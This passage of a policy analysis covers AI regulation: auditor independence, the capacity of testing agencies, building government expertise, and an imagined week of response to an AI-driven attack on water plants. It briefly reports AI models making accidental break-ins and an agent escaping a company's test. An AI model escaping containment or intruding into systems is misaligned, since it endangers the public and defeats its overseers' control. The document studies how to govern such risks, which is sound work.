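The FAA, Amodei's model for AI regulation, is also the best-known example of delegation going wrong. It has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. It then made the software more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change before they certified the aircraft. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

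The House Transportation Committee concluded in its 2020 report on the crashes that the FAA had delegated too much. It described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

Boeing employed the people who checked its work, so this case is evidence about the weakest kind of independence. An outside auditor would be freer to object but would know less about late changes to the product, and the FAA was misled because it did not know about one. Congress still kept the system. In December 2020 it tightened the FAA's control over the people Boeing selects and prohibited interference with them, but the FAA still could not do all the work itself.

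Several proposals would make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases, and that a common industry fund pay them. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors", like the board that Congress set up to oversee accounting firms after the Enron scandal. The FRONTIER Act bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but still lets the developer pay the auditor's fee. Random assignment with pooled funding seems best, because developers would neither choose nor pay their auditors and so couldn't reward them for leniency.

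### The case against approval

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) rejects compulsory testing before release altogether. Lyons wrote it in May for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, when the White House was considering a system like the one for approving new drugs.

Lyons argues that a government certificate for AI models would give a false sense of security. A drug has a fixed chemistry and risks that a trial can measure, but a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of requests, and even its developer cannot predict everything it will do. He also argues that licensing would protect the companies it was meant to control, because large companies can afford the cost of approval more easily than start-ups. He would rely instead on companies' concern for their reputation, and on lawsuits when they cause harm. He points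 out that Anthropic itself found the dangers of Mythos Preview and held the model back without being ordered to.

He is right that no test can show a model to be safe, but testing before release is still useful because it can reveal particular dangers. Britain's testers, for example, have found jailbreaks that companies could then fix. This is a better argument for compulsory testing than for certifying models as safe, which none of the main proposals would do.

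Whether the worry about start-ups is justified depends on the thresholds. A company that must spend $1 billion on AI before most of the rules apply is not a start-up in any ordinary sense, though thresholds can change.

Lyons's reliance on lawsuits is the weakest part of his case. Courts work well when the harm is moderate, the victims can identify who caused it, and the company can pay. An epidemic that someone started with a model's help might meet none of these conditions. His example of responsible conduct also dates from April, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' accidental break-ins in July. Good intentions and concern for its reputation do not help a company that has misjudged what its model can do.

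### When the tester is late

Compulsory testing works only if the tester has the capacity to finish the tests. If, to use illustrative numbers, developers submit 30 models a year and each test occupies one team for four weeks, the tests take 120 team-weeks a year, or the full-time work of about 2.3 teams. Two teams can finish 26 tests, so four models either wait or go untested.

If the models wait, the delay accumulates. Two teams would have a backlog of four models, or about eight weeks of work, at the end of the first year and 16 weeks of work at the end of the second. If developers submitted 60 models a year instead, the same two teams would be 34 models behind at the end of the first year, and a developer joining the queue at that point would wait well over a year.

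Even these figures are too kind, because they assume that a new model arrives whenever a team is free. In practice releases cluster, as they did on 22 September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released three models between them. Take the opposite extreme, in which models arrive at random and a developer releases its model untested if no team is free. A formula that engineers devised for telephone exchanges gives the share of models that slip through. If *a* is the average number of teams the work would occupy and *c* is the number of teams, the share is:

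(*a*^*c* / *c*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^*c* / *c*!)

With *a* = 2.31 and two teams, this is 2.66 ÷ 5.97, or 45%, so about 13 of the 30 models would go untested instead of four. The table shows the number untested each year under both assumptions.

| Test teams | 30 models, perfect timing | 30 models, random timing | 60 models, perfect timing | 60 models, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
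| 2 | 4 | 13 | 34 | 39 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 22 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

A time limit that let models wait a few weeks would give a result between the two. If models arrive at random times, a tester that wants to miss only about one in twenty needs five teams for 30 models and eight for 60. An agency therefore needs spare teams that are sometimes idle, which is hard to defend in a budget hearing. One large tester also needs fewer spare teams than several small ones, which is a reason to prefer a single agency over a market of verifiers.

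The range of models the law covers matters as much as how quickly they arrive. About seven models a year set a record on Epoch AI's index, and testing them would take little more than half of one team's time. Three teams could test nearly all of them on arrival, even if they came at random times. Stanford counted 87 notable models from industry in 2025, which would occupy almost seven teams with no spare capacity. OpenAI's wish to limit the test to the most capable models and exempt minor updates therefore has a practical justification as well as a commercial one. The drawback is that a model can be dangerous without setting a record, especially if its safeguards are poor.

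American drug law once had the same default as OpenAI's blueprint. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Starting in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer there, repeatedly judged the application for thalidomide incomplete, restarting the 60-day period each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress reversed the default and required the agency's approval before any sale.

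Kelsey's example suggests that a deadline can work if the tester can restart the clock when a company has not supplied what the tester needs. OpenAI's blueprint mentions no such power. Without it, a developer could hand over a model late, or with poor documentation, and let the time run out. Anthropic's framework discourages this by treating an evaluation without enough time or access as a violation. But under that rule, a developer that had cooperated fully could face a ban on its next release because its evaluator was overworked. A fair rule would stop the clock for delays the developer causes but not for those the tester causes.

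Tests may also take longer as models improve. Doubling the length of a test from four weeks to eight leaves the same share of models untested as doubling the release rate.

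## Plans for building government expertise and readiness

Compulsory testing needs officials who can run a test or judge someone else's, and passing a law doesn't produce them. Several recent plans therefore start by building this expertise and leave most of the rules for later. According to these plans, the work is likely to take years and to be useful whichever rules a legislature adopts.

### Three capacities

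In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers set out a detailed plan for the US government in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The plan calls for three capacities.

Situational awareness means that officials can find out what new models can do and how that affects national security. CAISI would lead on AI risks for the whole government, and other agencies would supply knowledge it lacks, for example about nuclear weapons. Congress would protect company employees who report dangers. The White House science office would draft a plan for mandatory reporting and testing, in case companies stop cooperating.

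The paper argues for building this capacity early because many of the best responses to a dangerous model don't involve AI. If a frontier model can help someone make a virus, cheaper and downloadable models will probably be able to do the same before long, and health agencies need the time in between to prepare.

Policy agility means changing the rules quickly when a new danger appears. An ordinary federal regulation can take two to three years, so a working group under the science office and the National Security Council would write playbooks in advance. These would list the legal powers available against each kind of danger and the people who need to know about it. The group would also report to Congress, at first every three months.

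Incident response means containing the damage after something goes wrong and learning from it. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would update its manuals and rehearse with AI companies. A new review board with subpoena power would investigate serious incidents. An earlier board for cyberattacks lacked that power and relied on part-time members. It completed three major investigations, and in one of them called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

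The plan's detailed budget covers only CAISI, at $59.2 million a year. It includes $34.2 million for 100 staff (a salary of $190,000 each, plus 80% for benefits and overheads), $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The total is nearly six times what Congress gives CAISI now, but only about 0.05% of private American investment in AI in 2024.

The $5 million for computing already looks too small. If CAISI's hundred staff used AI agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher did in October 2026, that money would cover about ten of them and leave nothing for running the tests.

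The events of 2026 support the plan's diagnosis better than its remedy. A playbook might have helped officials when they restricted Anthropic's models in June. But CAISI's leading role would depend on the White House, which sidelined it that year. More money would not have prevented that.

### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn similar advice into a general strategy. Governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend heavily on becoming able to regulate well later. The argument has four assumptions:

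- AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building institutions that can provide this oversight takes years.

The second assumption is a reason against writing detailed rules now. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of the governor's veto in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The last two assumptions are reasons against simply waiting, since a government that starts hiring when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

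They recommend measures that cost companies little:

- Developers report sensitive information to the government and publish the rest, and auditors later check what they say.
- The law protects whistleblowers.
- Agencies and allied governments set up secure ways to share what they learn.
- Regulators can update definitions and thresholds, and some rules take effect only when a stated condition occurs.
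- Governments test models themselves and help private testers grow.
- Officials write security standards to prevent the theft of models.
- Agencies hire more experts than they need today and keep a reserve corps of private specialists to call on in an emergency.
- Congress does not override state laws until it has decided what should replace them.

The burden on companies would be small in some cases. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

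They leave wider emergency powers off the list because a government that can force a company to change its model in a real emergency can also do so to punish the company. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning.

Their argument about cost is less convincing. They say governments should spend almost without limit, because so much is at stake that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth paying for. This might be right if the measures used only money, but the measures also compete for the same few experts and for ministers' attention. Because the argument justifies nearly every measure, a government cannot use it to choose between them, for example when deciding whether its next ten testers should work for CAISI or the NSA.

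The more serious problem is that delay may leave too little time to act. Keeping an option open helps only if there is enough warning to use it, and for AI the warning may be short. Officials who discover a dangerous ability in a closed model may have about six months before anyone can download a model that has it. Writing a regulation takes two to three years, and Congress may have to pass a law first. It passed only 27 in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's own count. Meanwhile, more businesses come to depend on the technology, which makes it harder to change, as Collingridge warned.

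Rules with a trigger are the best answer to this. Congress could decide now that developers must meet certain conditions before release if tests find a certain ability. But lawmakers would have to choose the trigger and conditions despite the uncertainty that they are supposed to wait out under this strategy. To work at this speed, radical optionality needs more binding law in advance than seems to be proposed.

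### Governments as users of AI

Officials may also need AI to do their own work. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (Forethought, 2025), Vaintrob argues that the US government is adopting AI too slowly to oversee companies that use it extensively. She found that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, leaving little for the civilian agencies that do most of the oversight.

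Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI in 41 agencies in 2025, five times the number in 2023. Part of the rise probably comes from clearer instructions on what to report. Of the projects for which agencies reported a stage, nearly 60% were still pilots or not yet running.

An agency can become more capable and still fall further behind the best AI models. Suppose an agency always uses AI that is a year behind the best. At the recent pace, the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete grows almost sixfold in a year. If the best models can do a six-hour task today, the agency's tools can do a task of about one hour. A year later, the best models can do a task of about 36 hours and the agency's tools can do a six-hour task. Both have improved at the same rate, but the gap has grown from about five hours to about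 30.

Vaintrob fears that an agency that puts off adopting AI will rush to do so in a crisis, with little time for testing. She also warns that a company that supplies AI to the government can use that position to influence policy or escape oversight, and that an agency without its own experts will struggle to compare products or replace one. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the AI projects in full use for which agencies gave this information. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages their risks.

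Britain shows how close the relationship between government and AI companies can become. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced a year of government AI fellowships backed by $1 million from Meta, and said that Anthropic would help build an assistant for job seekers. The money is too little to buy much influence, but if millions of people came to rely on the assistant, ministers would have a reason to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic, whose models their own institute tests.

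These risks don't justify keeping AI out of government. Agencies can protect themselves by using several suppliers, as the Pentagon now does, and by separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it, as Vaintrob suggests. Testers should also avoid relying on a developer's model to grade tests of that model.

### Pay, hiring and clearances

All these plans depend on people whom companies also want. Egan and colleagues found that the best-paid AI evaluation job in NIST's budget request for 2025 paid $164,000. OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 for similar work, plus shares in the company.

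Shares account for most of the difference in pay. Pave (2026), a company that sells pay data, reports a median share grant of $4.09 million for newly hired AI research scientists at one senior level. Such grants often vest over four years, so this one would be worth about $1 million a year. Matching it for the 20 AI scientists and general evaluators in the plan for CAISI would add about $20 million a year to a budget of $59.2 million. A government could afford that, but the ordinary federal pay scale stops just above the $190,000 salary in the plan.

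Britain has more freedom over pay. In July 2026 its Cabinet Office advertised for a director of AI innovation at up to £163,000, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). The job is to promote the use of AI in government departments, and its maximum salary is higher than Britain's AI Security Institute pays anyone below its senior leadership.

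Agencies that hire slowly lose candidates who have already accepted the lower pay. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, said in November that about 11,000 technologists had told her organisation they were interested in government work. According to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, many of the agencies she asks could not hire an interested candidate within two months. LawAI's *US Tech Force* puts ordinary federal hiring at about 100 days and a security clearance at two to six months or more. If the clearance process starts only after hiring ends, the leading model will have changed three to five times before the recruit can read a classified test result. Agencies can save months by letting people start on an interim clearance, but they use this option unevenly.

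### What governments have tried

The Biden administration's AI hiring drive brought in around 250 people in its first year and planned to add 500 more. Many were still on probation when President Trump took office, which made them easier to dismiss, though Brookings could not establish how many left. An older fellowship, the Presidential Management Fellows program, chose finalists centrally but left agencies to hire them. Over its last ten years, half the finalists never got a federal job, partly because agencies had to pay $8,000 for each one they hired.

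The Trump administration then cut the workforce and began recruiting again. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that almost 20,000 technology workers left under the cuts in 2025. One research group at the tax agency lost 63 people who had worked on AI. In December the administration announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire 1,000 engineers for up to two years. It pays early-career recruits $150,000 to $200,000, while an earlier fellowship's starting salary in Washington was $86,000.

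By May only ten Tech Force engineers had started work. By mid-November there were about 500, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is half the goal but twice what the Biden programme managed in a year, so higher pay and simpler hiring rules have probably helped. It is much less clear that the programme will help anyone oversee frontier AI. LawAI notes that the published list of projects covers software, data and digital services, and doesn't mention testing models.

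The two-year limit also means people leave soon after they learn how government works. A House bill would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

Britain's Incubator for AI, a team of about 60 that builds tools for public services, has tried to make technical work a career. In *How to build an AI team in government*, Wani (2026) credits good pay, a clear purpose, promotion for technical skill and less red tape. Wani helped write a guide based on the team, so this is a friendly account. The incubator also does not test frontier models, but the advice still fits the experience of Britain's AI Security Institute.

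### Moving between companies and government

People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them, and may want to go back. Federal rules stop government employees from taking outside pay or making decisions that would benefit them financially. These rules are awkward for technology managers because much of their pay comes as shares they receive years later.

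The Tech Force borrows managers who take leave from companies such as Microsoft. In March the Justice Department approved a plan to let them keep their deferred pay while they work for the government. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* that Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office, would not rule out conflicts of interest.

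The next month the same administration dropped Collin Burns as director of CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official explained only that the department had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post is right, the administration would not let a researcher who had left an AI company run the government's testing centre, although it had let a manager on leave from a technology company work in government while still due to receive shares.

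It would be more consistent to look at what recruits own and what they decide. They could sell their shares, as the chair of Britain's institute did, or stay out of decisions about their old employer. American law lets some officials who have to sell shares postpone the tax on their gains. Recruits cannot sell shares that a company has promised but not yet delivered, so those are harder to handle. Staying out of decisions is also difficult in a very small agency, which cannot test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models if half its experts have to avoid work on those companies.

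### One week from report to decision

Suppose a water company in Ohio finds that someone has changed the chemical settings at a treatment plant. Its security contractor finds traces of an AI agent that ran overnight, then finds the same traces at two other companies and calls CISA.

When an AI incident occurs, CISA first has to find out what kind it is. A criminal may be using an AI model, or an agent may have escaped from a company's test, as OpenAI's models did in July. Police can pursue the criminal, but only the developer can quickly stop its own test. Egan and colleagues want an official definition of an AI incident that distinguishes these cases. CISA also needs a 24-hour phone contact at each developer.

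On Tuesday the developer searches its records and finds the account behind the agent. Its lawyers worry that whatever it tells the government will be used in a lawsuit. A 2015 law protected companies that shared information about cyber threats, but it expired in September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it when Egan and colleagues were writing in November. Without such protection, or an agreement signed beforehand, the lawyers may delay the investigators by a day.

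On Wednesday CAISI's testers try to repeat the attack on a copy of the plant's network. They need the model without its safeguards. They also have to try the attack with other models, including downloadable ones, to learn whether restricting this one would achieve anything. Keeping two testers at work around the clock for a week takes nine people on 40-hour weeks, almost a third of CAISI's staff.

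By Thursday the testers know that the model can carry out the whole attack and that an open Chinese model can manage about half of it. Officials now look for a legal power that fits:

- CISA can give federal civilian agencies emergency orders. In 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a faulty product, but it cannot order a private water company to do anything.
- The president can block transactions under an emergency economic law, but only if the threat comes at least substantially from abroad.
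- The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from industry. Its main powers had also expired when Egan and colleagues wrote, so officials would have to check whether they were in force.
- Export controls can take a model away from foreigners, as they did in June, but this attacker may be American.

Congress designed none of these to make an American company change a model that an American is misusing. Officials would probably ask the developer to act, and the developer would probably agree after what happened to Anthropic.

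On Friday the officials decide how to respond. They could have the whole model switched off, but the water companies' own security teams may be using it to find the flaws. More narrowly, the developer could close the attacker's account and block the technique while CISA tells every water company what to repair. The officials record their reasons and set a date to review the decision. Over the weekend, the testers check whether the block works. The attacker also starts adapting the open model, and from then on repairs matter more than anything the developer does.

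A government could handle this week reasonably well if it had the contacts, agreements, cleared testers and list of powers in place before Monday. Rehearsals are an inexpensive way to find out what is missing. CISA held two on AI in 2024, the first with participants including OpenAI and Microsoft, and used the results to write a guide to sharing information. But the national plan for cyber incidents had gone eight years without a substantial revision, so a good rehearsal doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep the plan up to date.

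### The case for liability and resilience

A sceptic could conclude from this record that public bodies will always lag behind companies, because companies will pay more, hire faster and have the best models first. On this view, governments should stop trying to keep up and rely instead on lawsuits, insurance and a society that can withstand attacks, since these work without much official expertise.

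A major advantage of liability is that courts do not need to predict the danger. If a company expects to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to look for problems that no official has thought of. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected cost is $10 million, so a company that would have to pay for the damage should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk.

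This reasoning fails for the largest disasters. A company worth $2 trillion that causes $5 trillion in damage can lose only the $2 trillion. At the same odds, the expected harm to society is $5 billion, but the expected loss to the company is at most $2 billion, so it will spend too little on prevention. For smaller companies, the same problem arises with much smaller disasters. Winter and Bullock, who want stronger liability law, doubt that the existing law gives companies the right incentives.

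Liability can also undermine the other plans. Egan and colleagues report that a frontier developer's lawyers advised it not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation. Egan and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that cooperate. This protection should only prevent what a company tells investigators from being used against it, so that victims can still sue with other evidence. Protecting companies from liability for the harm itself would remove the incentive to prevent it.

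Insurers could add to the pressure by charging careless developers more. But they base prices on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, so in 1957 Congress provided up to $500 million more in government cover and capped the industry's liability. Insurance for rare disasters may therefore need government support.

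The sceptic's strongest argument is for resilience. Better defences at a water plant help against attacks using any model, including a downloaded Chinese one. Stocks of protective equipment help in an epidemic whether or not AI contributed to it. Governments should pay for such measures even if CAISI gets everything it wants.

Resilience is easier to build with some expertise in government, because a country cannot fix all its defences at once and testing frontier models shows which will fail first. Private auditors also need competent public supervision, as Winter and Bullock point out.

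Vaintrob suggests preparing in case the US government fails to keep up, for example by building independent testers, or institutions in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands that could do part of its work. This is a sensible precaution, but these backups would not be fully independent of the US government, as Britain's institute found in September 2026.
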